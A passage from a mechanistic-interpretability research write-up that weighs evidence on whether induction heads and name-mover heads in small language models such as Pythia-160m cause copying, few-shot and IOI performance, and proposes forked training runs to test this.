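The exclusion condition holds if the lower route has no effect. Chen and colleagues restrict the influence calculation to one head, but this does not close the lower route, because the restriction applies only to how they choose the texts. Training on those texts changes every weight in the model.

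A simple linear model shows how much this can matter. Let performance rise by b for each unit of head score and by c for each unit of skill in some other component. If the extra text raises the head score by h and the other component's skill by k, then

change in performance ÷ change in head score = b + c × k ÷ h

Dividing the change in the in-context learning score by the change in the head score gives the heads' true effect, b, only if c × k is zero. In an invented example, the text raises the head score by 0.10 and the in-context learning score by 0.05 nats, so the estimated effect is 0.5 nats per unit of head score. If 0.03 of the 0.05 nats came through another component, the heads contributed only 0.02, and their true effect is 0.2 nats per unit.

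The random controls don't help with this. They show that the selected texts matter more than other texts, but texts that are good for induction heads are probably also good for anything else that exploits repetition. For example, a head could raise the logit of every word that has already occurred, regardless of what came before it. This isn't induction, and even a one-layer model can do it. Such a head would learn a lot from "AczgAczgAczg". It would also help more at the 500th token than in the first 50, because more words have occurred by then.

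Texts selected for one induction head in the smallest model had about ten times as much estimated influence on the other induction heads as on the remaining heads, so the effect seems fairly specific, at least among the heads. The runs with extra text also performed about as well as the ordinary runs at general prediction and recalling facts, so the text didn't simply make the models better or worse overall. But an average over all predictions would hardly reveal a change in a component that helps only with words repeated late in a text.

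Chen and colleagues note that training data can affect a head through the parts it depends on, such as previous-token heads. This violates the exclusion condition only if those parts also affect performance other than through the head, which previous-token heads probably do.

In Pythia-160m, the intervention weakened some heads and strengthened others, and one head lost 0.26 of its induction score. Tracking only the strongest head could therefore be a poor measure of how much induction the model has lost or gained.

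A test that takes fairly little compute would be to ablate all the induction heads in two checkpoints from the same step, one from a duplication run and one from an ordinary run. If the gap in in-context learning disappeared, the duplication had worked mainly through the heads. If half the gap remained, about half of it probably had some other cause, though self-repair could make the result less clear.

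### Reweighting single tokens

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed how much individual tokens count in the loss. Their model is tiny, with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. They first measured how each head responds to each token. To do this, they perturbed the head's weights slightly, many times over, and computed

susceptibility = −covariance(overall loss, loss on the token − overall loss)

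This number estimates how the head's part in the solution would change if the token were more common in the data. Each token gets 16 of these numbers, one per head. Wang and Murfet then looked for the directions in which these lists of numbers vary most. The second direction largely separates tokens that complete a repeated pair from other tokens, especially word endings.

Tokens below −2 on this scale, far towards the repetition end, got a new weight in the loss. Tokens above 0 kept a weight of 1, and those in between got an intermediate weight. For instance, if the new weight is 4, a token at −1 has a weight of 2.5. They trained four models with each of the new weights 0, 1, 2 and 4.

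With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models with a weight of 1 usually had one induction head, and those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads showed a similar pattern.

This experiment is stronger than the Pythia result in one respect, because it prevents the heads from forming instead of delaying them. But Wang and Murfet didn't measure in-context learning or few-shot accuracy, so the experiment shows that repeated pairs control whether the heads form, but not what effect the heads have on performance.

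Their checks for side effects show that the exclusion condition would be hard to meet with this method. Removing the weight on repetition also changed how heads responded to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. On ordinary text, the model with a weight of 0 had the highest loss. The models with weights of 2 and 4 also had higher losses than the unaltered one, even though their induction heads were stronger. Wang and Murfet compared the losses for only one run of each kind, so small differences may be due to chance.

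### Training without credit for copying

Şahin and colleagues used a much simpler rule on a much larger model, with 1 billion parameters. Their method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. The loss excludes any token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the same text. If "Mrs Dursley" occurs twice, the second "Dursley" stays in the model's input but doesn't count towards the loss. The rule excludes 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

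HAPAX penalizes copying as well as failing to reward it, because an induction head's guess is wrong at every position that still counts toward the loss. Suppose "Mrs" came before "Dursley" earlier in the text and now comes before "Potter" for the first time. "Potter" counts, so a head that promotes "Dursley" makes the loss worse. If "Dursley" had come next, copying would have been right, but the loss would have skipped it.

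By the end of training, accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66% lower than in an ordinary model. Only 1 of the 128 heads ever scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and that head took 1,800 steps to rise gradually to that level. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the correct token less likely, which is expected if the loss penalizes copying.

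Skipping nearly a third of the tokens might harm copying no matter which tokens are skipped, so Şahin and colleagues also trained a control model that skipped the same number of tokens at random.

| At step 5,000 | Accuracy on repeated random sequences | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens skipped | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

So the choice of tokens matters and their number hardly does, at least up to step 5,000, where the control run stops.

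HAPAX weakens induction without removing it. The gap between the HAPAX model and the ordinary model was wider at step 5,000 than at the end, which suggests that the HAPAX model recovered some ability to copy later in training. Some prefix matching may be unavoidable, since even heads with untrained weights do it slightly when they receive information about previous tokens.

Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter version. It skips a token if the pair resembles an earlier pair, so "National" with a leading space counts as a repeat of "National" without one. It leaves out 52.5% of the tokens, and its accuracy on repeated random sequences was 89% below the ordinary model's.

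### What the in-context learning score tracks

In the ordinary model, the in-context learning score (loss at the 50th token minus loss at the 500th) rises suddenly early in training. In the HAPAX models, it gets worse as training goes on. Taken at face value, this would mean the HAPAX models hardly learn from context.

Şahin and colleagues then recomputed the score using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The ordinary model's score no longer rose suddenly, and it did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model's score. Most of the rise in the usual score therefore seems to come from copying.

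Copying alone could produce such a rise. Later tokens have more text before them, so more of them complete a pair that has already occurred. Suppose this is true of 10% of tokens at position 50 and 35% at position 500, and that learning to copy lowers the loss on these tokens by 1.5 nats (the numbers are invented). The average loss then falls by 0.15 nats at position 50 and by 0.525 at position 500, so the score rises by 0.375 nats.

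The same applies to the score that Chen and colleagues used. It also depends on the 500th token, and its baseline covers even earlier positions, where there is less to copy.

The two experiments conflict much less than they appear to. Both find lower scores on the usual measure of in-context learning when induction heads are late or weak. Their results are also consistent on extractive tasks, where the answer is in the prompt. The HAPAX model did worse than the ordinary model on all but one of the extractive tasks where the two differed significantly. When the task was to repeat the first of three words, its accuracy was 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. The experiments would conflict only if the in-context learning score measured every kind of learning from context.

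### Few-shot tasks that copying cannot solve

The result that seemed to conflict comes from 34 abstractive tasks, with five solved examples in each prompt. Şahin and colleagues tested every task both with ordinary prompts and with prompts whose examples excluded the right answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent at the end of training.

| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
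|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering whole passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The two models are about equal on average with ordinary prompts, but HAPAX is clearly ahead when the answer is excluded, doing better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the difference is significant. Going from one example to five raises accuracy on most tasks in both models, so they are learning something from the prompt.

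I would not read the lead with excluded answers as better abstractive learning, though.

Excluding the answer from the examples favours any model that avoids repeating what it has seen, which is what HAPAX trains a model to do. In the sentiment task, the answers are "positive" and "negative", so when the right answer is excluded, all five examples show the wrong one. The ordinary model falls from 64.6% to 2.7%, presumably because it repeats the only label in the prompt. HAPAX rises from 17.4% to 36.8%, but a model could do that just by avoiding the label it has seen, without judging sentiment.

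Tasks with many possible answers allow a fairer comparison, because the right answer rarely appears among the examples. The HAPAX model forms plurals correctly in 76.6% of cases, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary model, and past tenses in 78.2%, compared with 55.3%. Even on these tasks, the ordinary model may score lower because it repeats earlier answers, so it is safer to conclude that the HAPAX model kept its abstractive abilities than that it improved them.

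The exclusion condition matters for this result too. Performance stayed about the same when the heads were weakened, but HAPAX may also have helped by another route and hidden any harm. Besides discouraging repetition, HAPAX averages the loss over fewer tokens, so each remaining token counts about 1.5 times as much (1/(1 − 0.317)). The control that skips random tokens has the same reweighting, so its few-shot accuracy at the end of a full run would show how much the reweighting helps.

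The stricter version's results are mixed. With the answer excluded, it averages 12.8%, below the ordinary model's 15.1%, which could mean that abstractive learning suffers once copying is nearly gone. But this version discards over half of the training signal and has no random control of its own. It translates better than either of the other models, at 7.9%, and names capitals about as well as the ordinary model, at 29.1% against 30.7%.

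Another reason for caution is that the main comparison uses one random seed, although two further seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. The further seeds were run on different hardware and at a different numerical precision. Accuracy is also low on many of the tasks. On translation from Polish, for example, the ordinary model gets 1.7% and HAPAX gets 2.2%. Tasks that neither model can do provide little evidence about what the heads contribute.

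Function-vector heads still form under HAPAX, and ablating them harms abstractive tasks more than ablating the heads with high prefix-matching scores. This counts against a strong version of Yin and Steinhardt's idea that induction is a stepping stone to function-vector heads. Function-vector heads don't seem to need a sudden phase of strong induction first, although they may still need a weak one.

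In another ablation, Şahin and colleagues found that removing the two strongest previous-token heads reduces the ordinary model's accuracy almost to zero, while the HAPAX model loses less. The two models therefore seem to do the tasks in partly different ways. If so, HAPAX shows that a substitute was available, as in the case of the second assassin, but not that the ordinary model acquired its abilities without help from induction heads.

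### Which claims survive

For copying, the timing claim has the best support. In the Pythia runs, induction heads and the in-context learning score, which mostly reflects copying, moved together in both directions. The exclusion condition is untested, so other components may account for some of the change in the score. But the ablations by Olsson and colleagues make it unlikely that those components account for most of it in small models without MLPs. The same ablations support the implementation claim and, less directly, the formation claim.

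Whether copying requires these heads depends on how one identifies them. No particular head is necessary, since models readily form new ones. Even the usual attention pattern isn't strictly necessary, because the model that Şahin and colleagues penalised for using it learned to copy from the neighbouring position. It remains plausible that a model needs some heads that find and retrieve the repeated continuation. The HAPAX results are consistent with this, since copying fell as the heads became fewer and weaker, but they can't prove it, because the altered loss discouraged copying throughout the model.

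For abstractive tasks, HAPAX is good evidence against the claim that the dozen strong induction heads that appear suddenly in ordinary training are necessary, though it doesn't show that a model could manage with no induction at all. It is also evidence against the timing claim, because with the answer excluded, abstractive accuracy starts to rise at about the same point in both models, even though one of them never goes through the sudden transition.

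The formation claim for abstractive tasks is still open because it concerns what the induction heads contributed in the ordinary training run, and HAPAX is a different run. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations make the implementation claim look weak in models with more than 1 billion parameters. But those ablations were done on fully trained models, and induction heads could have contributed more when few-shot accuracy first began to rise.

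## An experiment that would test the claim for name-mover heads

To test whether name-mover heads made IOI performance emerge, researchers would have to change those heads while a model is training. A search of arXiv in October 2026 found no experiment that does this, though a single search could easily have missed one. The closest work is *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), which moves a head from the finished Pythia-160m into an early checkpoint but does not train the resulting model further. The experiment below is a proposal, and its outcomes are hypothetical.

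### Why copying names can make the task harder

Pythia-160m gets worse at IOI before it gets better. According to Dahiya and Blondin, its mean logit difference is −0.75 at step 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens), when it gives the right name the higher logit in only 32% of sentences. By the end of training the logit difference is 3.79. The loss on ordinary text keeps falling during the dip, so the model isn't getting worse in general.

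Heads that copy names are part of the cause. Dahiya and Blondin identified 21 heads that did harm at step 2,000. On new sentences, they replaced each head's output at the last word with its average over sentences in which no name repeats, and the logit difference rose by 0.80. In a separate test, they replaced only these heads' value vectors at the first "John" with those from a sentence with a different name there. The logit of "John" fell by 2.0 and that of the other name rose by 2.3, so the heads copy the name they attend to.

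Performance recovers at about the time another head, head 9 of layer 8 (counting from zero), starts to suppress "John". Removing this head from the finished model does more harm than removing any other. Its attention from the last word to the second "John" rises from less than 1% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000. When Dahiya and Blondin put the finished head's weights into the step 2,000 checkpoint, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, which is 35% of the way to its final value. Moving eight randomly chosen heads instead lowered it slightly.

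So in Pythia-160m, the name-movers may indeed be in place early, but performance may depend on something that develops later. The 21 harmful heads include head 6 of layer 4, which Tigges and colleagues saw become a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens. Their claim as a whole could still be right, because they also credited copy-suppression heads, and head 9 of layer 8 does much the same job as those. But the formation of name-movers alone is now less likely to have determined when performance appeared.

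### Six runs from one checkpoint

In a forked run, every continuation starts from the same checkpoint, trains on the same texts in the same order and differs in a single factor. Apart from small numerical noise, any later difference must come from that factor. A test of name-mover heads could use six continuations.

| Run | Change at the fork | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | None | Shows when performance normally appears and which heads become name-movers |
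| Name-movers blocked | The future name-movers can't copy names | Tests whether performance needs them |
| Control heads blocked | The same block on equally many other heads | Measures the general damage from blocking |
| Name-movers supplied | These heads get the weights they have later in the untouched run | Tests whether earlier name-movers bring performance forward |
| Control heads supplied | Equally many other heads get their later weights | Measures the general effect of moving weights |
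| Suppressing head supplied | The head that pushes "John" down gets its later weights | Tests whether performance is waiting for suppression |

The fork has to come before any head copies names. Dahiya and Blondin also studied a separately trained 160M model, where the harmful copying was already measurable at step 1,800, the earliest step they tested. Step 512, or 1.1 billion tokens, is probably early enough, and scoring every head at that checkpoint would show whether it is.

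Forking from only one checkpoint would tie the result to one set of starting weights. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, giving ten starting points per size. The runs differ in their starting weights and in how the training text is divided into batches. The data are available in the order each run used, so researchers can replay them exactly. An exact restart also needs the training algorithm's running averages of past gradients. If these weren't saved, repeating the first 512 steps would recreate them using 0.4% of the compute of a full run.

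Name-movers supplied at step 512 may hurt performance at first, making the dip earlier and deeper, because nothing would yet steer them away from "John". But Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once the model can copy the repeated name. If so, early name-movers would make the suppressing head form sooner, and performance would then improve. Dahiya and Blondin also say that the training data may determine the order in which the heads form, in which case early name-movers might only prolong the dip.

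### Stopping a head from copying names

Switching off the future name-movers would also remove anything else they do. A narrower intervention would change only their value vectors. Whenever one of these heads reads a name in the training text, it would get the average of its value vectors over a long list of names instead of the vector for that name. The head could still pass on that a name is there, but not which name it is. The value-vector swap by Dahiya and Blondin suggests this is the right place to intervene, since changing those vectors at one position was enough to change the name the heads supported.

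A blocked head could still learn to read the name from the next word, where a previous-token head has copied it. The model that Şahin and colleagues penalised for induction learned a similar workaround, copying from a neighbouring position. The block should therefore also cover the word after each name, and researchers should check at every checkpoint whether changing the name in a sentence still changes the blocked heads' output.

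A blocked head could also learn to copy words in general, and so become able to copy names without being trained on them. To detect this, researchers could test each checkpoint with the block on and with it briefly off. If the model can do the task only with the block off, the head has learned to copy names but the model has not developed a substitute for it.

The runs with supplied heads could use the procedure of Dahiya and Blondin, who moved a head's query, key, value and output weights, along with its own biases, and let the early model compute everything else. The suppressing head still worked when moved from step 143,000 to step 2,000, so the model's way of encoding information was similar enough at both steps for that head. Name-movers may not transfer as well, especially to step 512. Training could also overwrite them before the rest of the model learns to use them, so some of the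 runs should hold their weights fixed for the first few hundred steps.

### What to record

Researchers would save a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about every 105 million tokens, which is twenty times as often as the public checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they would score all 144 heads for name copying, whether or not a circuit search selects them. The usual name-mover score has a cutoff and ignores attention, so it would be better to record how much each head raises the name's logit and how much attention it gives each name.

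Logit difference alone could mislead in the blocked runs. If a head learns to push "John" down, the difference rises even though nothing has promoted "Mary". Dahiya and Blondin use a stricter measure that includes a name absent from the sentence, such as "Alice":

three-name margin = logit of "Mary" − the larger of (logit of "John", logit of "Alice")

Suppose the logits are 12 for "Mary", 10 for "John" and 12.5 for "Alice", a name that isn't in the prompt. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 2, which looks like success, but the margin of "Mary" over "Alice" is −0.5. Recording both measures would show whether a blocked run had replaced the name-movers or learned to rely only on suppressing the wrong name.

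To find substitutes, researchers would look for heads that copy names in the blocked runs but not in the untouched run, then ablate them together. If they ablated the heads one at a time, self-repair could hide the effect. Wang and colleagues found that removing the three main name-movers in GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by only 5%.

Researchers can test the implementation and formation claims using only the untouched run. They can ablate its name-mover heads after performance has risen and, in a separate test, reset those heads to their weights from step 512.

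### What the results would mean

The combinations below assume that the control runs learn IOI at about the usual time.

| Name-movers blocked | Name-movers supplied early | What follows for these heads |
|---|---|---|
| Performance never appears | Performance comes earlier | The necessity and timing claims are both supported |
| Performance never appears | Performance comes no earlier | The necessity claim is supported, but another component comes last, so the timing claim fails for earlier formation |
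| Performance comes late, with substitutes | Performance comes earlier | The necessity claim is false and the timing claim is supported |
| Performance comes late, with substitutes | Performance comes no earlier | The necessity claim is false, and the heads can hold performance back but not bring it forward |
| Performance comes at the usual time | Performance comes no earlier | The necessity and timing claims are both false |

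If the name-movers are blocked, the model seems most likely to learn the task late, using substitute heads. When Singh and colleagues trained their small model with only one active second-layer head, it still learned the task, but later. Suppose that performance appears at step 3,000 in the untouched run, at 3,100 with control heads blocked and at 5,200 with name-movers blocked, and that in the last run a new head starts to copy names at step 5,000. Blocking the control heads delays performance by 100 steps, so about 2,100 of the 2,200 steps of delay in the last run come from losing the name-movers. The necessity claim is then false for the whole run but true for performance by step 4,000, and the formation claim can still be true.

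It would still be unclear whether performance had depended on the substitute head forming. Another fork could settle this by starting from step 4,500 of the blocked run and blocking the new head as well. If performance is now delayed until a third head forms, its timing depends on when some head learns to copy names, whichever head that is. If performance still appears at step 5,200, the new head's formation coincided with it but didn't cause it.

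Researchers can't just repeat this until they have blocked all the heads. Only attention heads can bring a name to the last position, so a model in which no head can tell names apart is bound to fail, and its failure wouldn't be evidence about name-movers in particular. The most informative test would block every head that promotes names but leave the suppressing heads working.

If performance comes at the usual time despite the block, the three-name margin shows why. If the margin is normal, substitutes took over immediately, as they might if several heads were already learning to copy names. The name-movers could then still satisfy the formation claim as a group. If the margin is low but the logit difference is normal, suppression is enough for a normal score on the usual measure of IOI. The formation claim would then be doubtful too, and much of what researchers call IOI performance would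 not depend on copying the right name.

### Choosing the heads before they form

The block has to begin before anyone can see which heads will copy names. Researchers can therefore train the untouched run first, note which heads become name-movers, and then return to the checkpoint where the runs fork. They should choose the heads that copy names while performance is rising, since a list from the end of training could be quite different. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists four name-movers for Pythia-160m, in layers 8, 9 and 10, and classes head 6 of layer 4 as an induction head.

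A list of heads from one training run can't be used for another. Dahiya and Blondin selected 21 harmful copying heads in the public Pythia-160m and 12 in the separately trained model, but only two positions are on both lists. Two random selections of those sizes from 144 heads would share 1.75 on average (12 × 21/144), so the overlap is about what we would expect by chance. Each of the ten starting points therefore needs its own run without intervention to identify its heads.

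Researchers could also decide in advance where name copying should form. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method for controlling which parts of a network each piece of training data can change. The method multiplies the gradients by data-dependent masks, often 0 or 1, and leaves the forward pass unchanged. For example, when the next token is a name that has already occurred, a mask could stop the loss on that token from changing the value and output weights of all but two chosen heads. If the method worked, those two would become the name-movers, and researchers would know which heads to block or delay.

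The masks would not stop other heads from learning to copy other kinds of repeated words and then copying names too. They would also make the run unusual, since a result from routed training would show what name-movers do when they form in a chosen place. That is weaker evidence about the heads that formed in the original Pythia run.

### Side effects and the number of runs

The block could slow learning in general, which would violate the exclusion condition. The loss on ordinary text can be used to correct roughly for this. In Pythia-160m, Dahiya and Blondin measured a loss of 3.140 at step 2,000 and 2.964 at step 3,000, a fall of 0.176. If the block raised the loss by 0.02 at that stage, the model would be about 110 steps behind (0.02/0.176 × 1,000). That could explain a delay of 100 steps in IOI but is unlikely to explain one of 2,000. Damage to the model's predictions of a few kinds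 of word may barely change the average loss, so it would help to record the loss on names separately.

Control heads should resemble the name-movers without copying names, and such heads may be hard to find. Dahiya and Blondin built 200 control sets by matching each harmful head with others in its layer, using features such as its attention to each name and the size of its output. In the public model, replacing the harmful heads raised the logit difference by 1.09, while no control set raised it by more than 0.06. In the separately trained model, however, the best control set did almost as well as the chosen heads (0.316 against 0.319). Some heads that look like controls may therefore have much the same effect as the heads being tested, and blocking them would make the name-movers seem less important than they are. Using several control sets for each starting point would reveal this problem.

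The number of starting points depends on how much the delay varies. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average delay of δ steps at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

number of starting points = 8 × (s/δ)²

where s is the standard deviation of the delay between starting points. If s is 300 steps, about eight are enough to detect a delay of 300 steps, or slightly more because the sample is small, but a delay of 150 steps needs 32. A few pilot runs would give an estimate of s.

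Ten starting points would give only moderate support to the necessity claim. If performance failed to appear in all ten blocked runs, the chance of it appearing in any one run could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it failed to appear in thirty out of thirty runs, that upper limit would fall to about 10%.

Training all six continuations from step 512 to step 10,000, for ten starting points, takes about 570,000 steps, roughly as many as four full runs of Pythia-160m. Testing the necessity claim takes more compute, because a blocked run that hasn't learned IOI by step 10,000 has to continue to step 143,000. Extending all ten blocked runs would add the equivalent of more than nine full runs. The model is small, though, and most of the questions about timing can be answered with the shorter runs alone.

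### What existing runs could add

Researchers could gather some evidence without training new models. For each of the ten 160M runs, they could find when name-mover heads form and when IOI performance rises, then check whether runs in which the heads form later also learn the task later. With ten runs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level.

There may be too little variation between runs to measure. Van der Wal and colleagues find that training follows much the same course whatever the seed, and they think core abilities emerge at a consistent stage. The public checkpoints are also so far apart that all ten runs might appear to learn IOI at the same one or two checkpoints. However, Dahiya and Blondin found large differences in the depth of the dip, with the lowest accuracy ranging from 15% to 36% across nine of the additional runs.

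Even a strong correlation would be only observational evidence, because a new seed changes much more than the name-movers. A model whose early batches contain a lot of dialogue might learn sooner both to copy names and to suppress repeated ones. Three of the nine runs changed only the order of the data, and three changed only the starting weights. Comparing these two groups could show whether data order or starting weights affect timing more, but both affect every head and MLP in the model.

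Existing runs could still be strong evidence against the claim if IOI performance rose in one of them well before any head copied names. The variation in when performance rises across ordinary runs would also show how long a delay in a blocked run must be to count as unusual.
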